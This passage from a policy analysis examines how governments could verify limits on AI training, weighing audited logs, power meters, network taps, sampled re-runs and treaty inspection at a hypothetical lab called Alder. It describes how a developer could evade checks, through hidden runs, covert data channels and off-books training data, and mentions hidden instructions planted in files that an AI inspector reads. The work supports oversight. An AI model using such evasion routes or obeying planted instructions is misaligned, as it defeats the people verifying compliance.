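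A verifier would therefore have to compare the training data with the stronger model's stored answers, which would expose material from both companies. Looking for exact matches would not be enough, because a company might paraphrase outputs before training on them, as Dean and Larsen note. It is also hard to say how much distillation should worry a regulator. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of research questions, includes finding better ways to put an upper limit on the ability a model can gain from distillation.

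### Many small experiments

Developers run many experiments before they commit to a large run. Epoch's study of research spending, which covers the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, finds that less than half of that spending goes to final training runs. A rule that applies only to single large runs does not cover the rest. For example, a thousand experiments of 10^22 FLOP each would together reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though each is far below it.

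Lifland argues that delaying large runs does less to slow AI if the experiments continue. Better training methods would accumulate unused, and progress could jump once a large run was approved. Other developers or states could also steal the methods in the meantime. Limiting the experiments might slow progress considerably. Larsen's best guess is that cutting research compute tenfold would make a period of rapid, AI-driven progress six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

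Instruments could measure how many chip-hours a company spends on training of any kind. It would be hard to tell from their readings whether a thousand experiments are unrelated or are parts of one model, especially since some training methods let the parts communicate only rarely. A job log that links each experiment to its code, its data and the job that launched it would help an auditor add up the parts that belong to one model.

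The purpose of an experiment is harder to establish than its size. If a rule depends on purpose, somebody has to read the code and understand the research.

### What efficiency gains do to a fixed threshold

While growing runs push ordinary models over a fixed FLOP threshold, better training methods eventually let developers match today's frontier models without reaching it.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates from the prices users pay that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. The rate depends heavily on the test and on how researchers measure it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year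 on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

A regulator should not lower a compute threshold 13-fold a year on this basis, because the evidence concerns the cost of running a model, not the computation used to train it. Cheaper chips, more efficient serving software and thinner profit margins all reduce the cost of an answer without changing the number of operations in the training run.

Developers can even use more training compute to make a model cheaper to run. Compare two invented models that score equally well:

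| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 100 billion | 20 billion |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Operations per token when running | 2 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^10 |

The smaller model needs a fifth as much computing to run but twice as much to train, which takes it over the EU's threshold. Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. This shows how quickly abilities spread to machines that nobody monitors, but these models too may have needed very large training runs.

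To adjust a threshold properly, a regulator would have to track how many operations it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. If that number fell threefold a year, a rate invented for illustration, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to about 10^24 after two years. At 13-fold a year, it would have to drop to 6 × 10^22, which 1,000 H100s could reach in less than a day at 40% of their peak. From outside, a site of that size is about as conspicuous as a supermarket. Lowering the threshold therefore makes outside observation less useful and increases the amount of harmless work that needs checking.

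### Approving models or limiting training

A government could avoid some of these problems by changing the rule. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes two approaches. Inference-only verification aims to establish that the monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.

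Under the inference-only approach, the verifier checks whether a model on the approved list produced a given output, and no longer has to determine what the work is for. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which network taps capture enough evidence to identify every pass through a model, and the verifier checks a random sample in an isolated facility. Reinforcement learning on the monitored chips would fail this check as soon as the updated model began generating answers, because its weights would no longer match the approved ones.

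Inference is also easier to re-run than training. For a trillion-parameter model, the verifier can check any answer with one 2-terabyte copy of the weights, while checking training requires a series of 14-terabyte snapshots.

As Lui notes, the plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls for inference-only verification first and verified training later. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a set of recommendations and a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040.

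The case for this order is strongest if governments want to pause training soon. In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools for checking them are not ready. Inference-only verification would let them reopen to serve customers, which would make a pause much cheaper.

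The first measures might not have to be perfect. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026) lists several, any one of which would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. The paper's rough guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, unless AI greatly sped up the research. Governments could use that year to develop better measures.

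But the measures on that list are demanding. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, but Amodo Design estimates that wiping one server tray would take about 43 minutes. Another is to re-run outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden data. In Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms for governing inference, 15 build on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state.

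Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. She does not call that approach useless or want everyone to turn to training verification instead. She also notes that training verification, though arguably harder, would allow some training to continue.

The timetable in *AI 2040* supports her caution. Larsen says that companies in the scenario resume scaling up their models in January 2030, at most about a year after the deal. Every new model on the approved list has to come from a training run, so the second stage would have to be ready almost as soon as the first. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept for their secret-preserving proofs of training is about three years away. Work on training verification therefore cannot wait until inference-only verification succeeds.

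An approved model can also contribute to forbidden work by writing training data for a hidden site or helping design a better training method, and every answer would pass the check. Lifland raises a related problem with limits on a company's internal use of its models. The company could use publicly available models to do AI research and bring the results inside.

Another objection, which Larsen attributes to Tom Davidson, is that the plan accumulates "dry tinder". It would keep a great deal of computing power away from research into more capable AI, and companies could redirect that power quickly if the agreement collapsed. Clusters with slow physical links between groups of chips would take longer to convert to training than clusters barred from it only by a rule.

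Inference-only verification is the better starting point for a short pause, and for sites that only serve customers. It is a poor basis for an agreement that lets development continue slowly, because inspectors would have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. The plan in *AI 2040* would make the second stage easier by requiring companies to publish all their AI research, which would leave them fewer secrets to protect from inspectors. A government that followed the same sequence without requiring publication would face a much more intrusive second stage.

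### Finer rules expose more of the work

How much of the work a verifier has to see depends on how fine a distinction the rule draws:

| Rule | What the verifier has to examine |
|---|---|
| The chips stay off | Power readings |
| Only approved models run | Fingerprints of all traffic, the approved weights and a sample of requests and answers |
| No training run exceeds a certain number of FLOP | Records of every job, with enough code and data to show which jobs built the same model |
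| No training on a certain model's outputs | The training data and where it came from |
| No research that makes models more capable | The code, results and purpose of each experiment |

The last rule leads towards what AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* calls whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the leading AI companies and could read their internal messages and work logs. According to the article, this could work without new technology, given enough political will. Each country's inspectors would also see nearly everything the other's companies know about building AI.

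A sealed facility or a cryptographic proof could keep most of this material from human inspectors, but either one would still have to cover it. The alternative is to ban all training at a site. This needs much less access to code and research than a ban on dangerous training, but it also stops a hospital from fine-tuning a model on its own records there.

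## What a full monitoring regime would ask of a developer

A developer would face these methods together, so this section illustrates their combined burden on one hypothetical company, Alder. Alder owns one site with 100,000 H100s. The site is worth about $5 billion, at the same cost per unit of computing as the $35 billion data centre discussed earlier. Alder trains a model with a trillion weights on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or about six weeks at 40% of the chips' peak speed. The site serves customers and runs experiments for the rest of the year.

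### Audited reports only

Under this regime, Alder changes its scheduling software to record every job in a log like the one Dean and Larsen propose, but installs no equipment. The six-week run alone accounts for about 104 million chip-hours.

Before the run, Alder sends the regulator an estimate of the FLOP it will take. Every two weeks, it publishes how it divided its computing among uses. An outside auditor reads the full log and examines the code and data behind a sample of projects, but does not need the weights. The auditor can do most of this in Alder's offices. Someone should still compare the number of chips in the log with delivery records, or count a sample of chips at the site.

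The chips lose almost no speed. The larger costs are staff time and the research plans that the log reveals to the auditor.

If Dean and Larsen are right that an audit could be accurate to within 6%, it could miss the work of 6,000 of Alder's chips. Those chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 24 days but would need more than six years to reach 10^27. Audited reports could therefore be enough for a government that worries mainly about the very largest runs and can prosecute a company that lies.

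### Adding meters and sampled re-runs

Alder now also lets technicians install a power meter between its chips and any batteries that smooth their power draw. A hidden run on 6,000 chips would use about 6% of the site's peak AI power, far below the smallest share at which researchers have tested such a meter. So the regulator also puts current sensors on 100 chips chosen at random, which gives a 99.8% chance that at least one sensor is on a chip in the hidden run.

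To allow re-runs, Alder saves 10,000 snapshots of the training run, about one every six minutes. The disks to store them cost about €2.5 million. If each save stopped training for five seconds, a figure invented for illustration, the run would lose 1.3% of its time.

The regulator later re-runs 60 random segments, enough for a 95% chance of finding a false one if 5% are false. The re-runs would take about six hours on Alder's whole site, but Alder controls those machines. A separate cluster of 1,000 H100s would take 26 days. The cluster would cost about $50 million, though the regulator could use it to check several developers.

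A domestic regulator can read the code and data under a legal duty of confidentiality, so it doesn't need a facility that hides them from its staff. If the regulator accepts small numerical differences between the original run and the re-run, Alder can train at normal speed. If it requires exact repetition, the six-week run would take between 17 hours and three and a half days longer, based on the 1.6–8.2% slowdown estimated for a small model.

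Inspectors visit to install the sensors, watch Alder make recordings of its declared work over several days, and check a sample of chips. Alder has to tell the inspectors whenever it changes what it runs, or the sensors may raise false alarms.

### A regime for rivals

Now suppose Alder's government has an agreement with a rival state, which wants to check Alder's site. MIRI's 2026 system overview, a working draft, describes equipment for this situation. It assumes that each government has some of the world's best hackers and might conspire with its own companies.

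In the overview's design, neither side relies on a chip made by the other, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits that an inspector could find. Both sides need to trust only simple parts that they can inspect, such as glass splitters for optical cables. Each side does its own calculations on its own computers, and the two sides compare the results.

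Alder divides the chips that serve customers into pods of a few hundred. With 256 chips per pod, it would have 391 pods. All traffic in and out of a pod passes through a tap that sends the rival only hashes, and a second device removes messages hidden in the traffic. Sensors monitor for radio and sound signals that might bypass the taps. Cameras or guards record who enters the building and which machines they touch.

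Alder keeps the original data and a list of what each part of the traffic was. It also provides a secure room for three small clusters of computers, one trusted by Alder's side, one by the rival and one by a third party. The clusters might fill only three server racks. Because the room is inside Alder's building, confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.

For each check, the rival sends randomly selected hashes into the room over a one-way link, and Alder supplies the matching data. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the work and determines whether it followed the rules. A cluster can give the heavy calculations to an ordinary AI chip without revealing Alder's declared result, so the chip cannot copy it. If all three clusters agree, they release a short message, which normally lists only the hashes they checked.

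If Alder cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. A re-run that gives a different result could mean that Alder lied or that a machine malfunctioned. MIRI's overview recommends that both sides agree in advance how to investigate such cases. Otherwise a violator could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction, or repeated false accusations could destroy the agreement.

The checks do not have to be perfect, because a violator that wants to stay hidden has to escape every one of them. The overview's condition for deterrence is:

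chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

If each day's checks had a 1% chance of exposing a violation, and the days were independent, a violation that lasted a year would have a 97% chance of being exposed.

The overview's design goals are equipment that costs less than 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%, and deployment within weeks or months. For Alder, the cost limits are $500 million and $50 million. Nobody has built the system to find out whether it can meet these goals. Based on Cankaya and colleagues' estimate, storing a year of the site's answers would cost up to about €22.5 million.

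Customers would hardly notice the monitoring, but daily memory wipes, if the agreement required them, would cost Alder 3% of its working time.

Training is much harder to monitor. Alder's six-week run needs fast connections between all its chips, so the rival would have to treat the whole training cluster as one unit or tap its much busier internal cables. In the online discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, one commenter suggests starting with inference and auditing models after training until methods for verifying training are ready. A stricter agreement might make Alder wait for those methods before training, which would delay it far more than a 3% slowdown.

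### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. They think each could work alone if fully developed, and that using several would make up for weaknesses in any one.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Clearest view of what the chips do | Unsolved technical problems, untrusted suppliers and perhaps a need for new chips |
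| Network taps | Some versions work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Some versions work with existing chips | Probably need separate trusted clusters to analyse the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, with precedents | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Simple, with precedents | Depend on whether people can lie undetected |
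| National intelligence | May not need the other side's cooperation | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one exposed it would be about 88%. Alder's site would mainly use taps, sensors and re-runs. Interviews and a whistleblower programme could still work if someone had compromised the equipment.

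In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe combines special-purpose verification hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where confidential checks can run.

According to these plans, verification needs a lot of preparation but no scientific breakthrough. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could probably get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until engineers make substantial progress. They think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance much sooner. The "weeks or months" in MIRI's overview refers to deployment, while Harack and colleagues' five years include developing the technology, so the two estimates do not conflict.

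The plans differ on which sites to monitor. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for months. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If they can, a regime will have to cover small data centres as well as Alder's main site.

They also differ on where to check the data. A shared data centre would be easier to guard than a secure room at every site, but Alder would have to send its confidential data there.

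### How monitoring can leak secrets

Even a simple power meter can reveal something about the design of a model. During its training run, Alder's site does about 8 × 10^19 operations a second. If its power draw rises and falls every five seconds, each training cycle takes:

(8 × 10^19) × 5 = 4 × 10^20 FLOP

For a dense model, the usual formula for training compute then gives:

weights × tokens per cycle = (4 × 10^20) / 6 ≈ 6.7 × 10^19

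A competitor who guessed that each cycle used 67 million tokens could work out that the model had a trillion weights. They could then estimate from the length of the run how much data Alder used.

Records of network traffic can be just as revealing, even when the traffic is encrypted. During training, the volume of gradients that the chips exchange in each cycle indicates the number of weights. Customers are also at risk, because encryption does not normally hide the length of a message. If a chatbot sends each token (a word or part of a word) in its own packet, the packet sizes show the length of each token in order, which narrows down what the text could be. Hashes of very short pieces of text carry a similar risk.

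Recording less detail is one safeguard, but it also weakens detection, as slow meters did in the power simulations. A better solution is to keep the detailed readings in a sealed device that reports only an alarm. MIRI's overview describes this approach for radio and sound sensors. It also cites CIVET, a system for inspecting nuclear warheads that analyses radiation readings and shows inspectors only a yes-or-no result.

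Even a yes-or-no device could leak information if the rival had tampered with it. It might encode information in the timing of its answers, or fail on purpose to send one bit. Under the overview's proposal, each answer would therefore pass through Alder's own equipment, which would forward it at a fixed or random time. The rival would get a copy of the forwarded signal to check that Alder had not changed it. Both sides would also agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

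Reviewing code and conversations is harder, because the result depends on what they mean. The overview cites a design called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI system reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so the answers to 1,000 questions could reveal at most 250 bytes. The AI system would also have to resist instructions hidden in the files to mislead it.

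The acceptable leak rate depends on the secret. At 1,000 bits a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but copying a 3,000-byte description of a new training method would take 24 seconds. According to the overview, limiting leaks to below a few thousand bits a second is much more achievable than preventing them entirely. Such a limit might be enough to stop Alder from secretly getting useful results out of its pods. The room where the rival's computers handle Alder's data needs much stricter protection, which is more practical for a few racks than for a whole data centre.

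These safeguards are expensive to install widely. According to the overview, power-line filters built to the standards of secret government facilities are made in small numbers and assembled and tested mostly by hand. Confidential computing would need less construction, but *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that current versions are generally unsuitable for running or training the most powerful models.

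### How much of this is ready

Amodo Design has graded the 17 workstreams needed for the taps and re-runs in the *AI 2040* plan. The firm rated four as active and most of the others as not started or not on track, according to *Fides*, an open-source software test of parts of the system.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists the parts that are not on track, including security for the computers that do the re-runs, reporting the results, checking that technicians have installed the taps correctly, and physical security. Work on having experts attack the re-run system has not started.

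Closing those gaps matters more than improving the algorithms further. A tap that misses one cable, or a re-run computer that an intruder controls, could make every later check worthless. *Fides* also lists software for exactly repeatable inference as not started. MIRI's overview argues, however, that a verifier could reproduce results exactly if the developer recorded a few details of how the chips did the calculations, and its author has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights.

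Some pilots are under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes one that combines taps and re-runs on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing has an 18-month project to monitor 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute will choose its own ways to attack the system, and the results will be public even if the attacks succeed. One target is to estimate the amount of computation from power use with an error of at most 10%.

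Alder's site has more than 6,000 times as many chips as Lucid's test. Lucid says that scaling to 100,000 chips is unsolved and that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Cankaya adds that nobody knows whether factories could make enough secure taps in time.

Five years of serious work starting at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2031. In its *AI 2040* scenario, the AI Futures Project assumes that, without a deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. If that is even roughly right, an early agreement would have to rely mostly on inspectors, records, whistleblowers and simple limits on what the chips can do.

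### What the law already allows

The EU already has most of the powers it would need for audited reports. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and request technical access to it, including its source code. Neither article mentions entering a data centre or installing a meter. Alder could agree to a meter, but the Commission would probably need a new law to impose one.

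US federal law requires less. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report August 2026 Edition* (2026). The order relies on voluntary cooperation for early access to models. Alder would have stronger duties under the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill from two members of the House of Representatives. Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) says the bill would require developers to disclose information about their models and get audits from Independent Verification Organizations.

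These auditors would monitor risk continuously and report at least twice a year to CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards and testing, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner commentary that supports the bill. The commentary compares the checks to crash tests of a finished product, so the checks would not necessarily show whether Alder had declared all its training. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) proposes limits on both development and deployment, with verification, reporting and independent audits. These measures are closer to what a regulator would need to monitor training runs.

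The US government also has some indirect power through export controls, which it has used to restrict access to American models. Senators warned in a letter (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) that even justified interventions can do harm if the standards are opaque or unpredictable. A monitoring regime built on such powers would leave Alder unsure what it had to show and what might happen if it fell short.

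American inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a private data centre if its owner refuses to let them in. The Supreme Court set this rule for workplace safety inspectors in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). Inspectors can get a warrant without evidence of a violation if they chose the business under a neutral plan. Random inspections of data centres might meet that standard. The Court has allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but has not added AI to them.

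The 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention also sets a precedent for foreign inspectors. Under it, the government first asks a plant's owner for consent to an inspection and needs a warrant if the owner refuses. An AI treaty would need similar legislation before a rival country's inspectors could visit Alder.

Trade-secret law generally lets a government demand information but limits what officials can do with it. US federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, so the government may owe compensation if it breaks a promise to keep them confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act requires European authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. These rules give Alder some protection from its own regulator but very little from a rival state that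 has learned its secrets.

### What developers have said

Employees of AI developers have asked for better verification tools. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The statement does not commit any company to using the tools. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like AI companies to start designing them voluntarily.

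The companies' leaders have since gone further in supporting limits. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development on a single day in September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explains that the industry's proposals depend on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation, and lists competition, profits and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

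Supporting a limit is a much smaller step than letting an outsider read every job record or put taps on the cables. Amodo is still asking companies and governments which claims they most want to verify. Lucid's first test site belongs to a research institute, not a leading developer. Alder would probably accept monitoring more readily if its competitors faced the same rules, since a 3% slowdown matters less when everyone has it, but equal treatment would not protect its secrets.

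### The three regimes compared

Nobody has run any of these regimes in full, so the figures marked "est." are estimates for Alder's site, based on published estimates, small experiments and the assumptions above.

| | Audited reports only | Reports, meters and sampled re-runs | System for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs | Logging software | A site power meter and sensors on 100 chips | Taps on 391 pods (est.), radio and sound sensors, and a secure room |
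| Stores | A log of every job | The log and 140 petabytes of snapshots (est.) | All traffic in and out, up to 1,260 petabytes a year (est.) |
| Hands over | The log, with code and data for some projects | The same, plus power readings and snapshots for re-runs | Hashes and short results; the original data stays on site |
| Allows on site | Auditors, and perhaps a chip count | Technicians and occasional inspectors | Foreign inspectors, constant surveillance and the rival's computers |
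| Loses in speed | Almost nothing (est.) | About 1%, or up to about 10% with exact repetition (est.) | 10 milliseconds per answer, plus 3% with daily wipes (est.); training may have to wait |
| Main extra cost | Staff time | €2.5 million for disks and a share of a $50 million cluster (est.) | $50–500 million for equipment (design goal) |
| Main risk to secrets | An auditor leaks research plans | An official leaks code, data or weights | A rival's device leaks ideas or customers' text |
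| Legal basis | Mostly exists in the EU, partly in the US | Consent or new laws | A treaty and new laws |
| Readiness | Could start now | Instruments exist, but need tests at full-sized sites | About five years of serious work (est.) |
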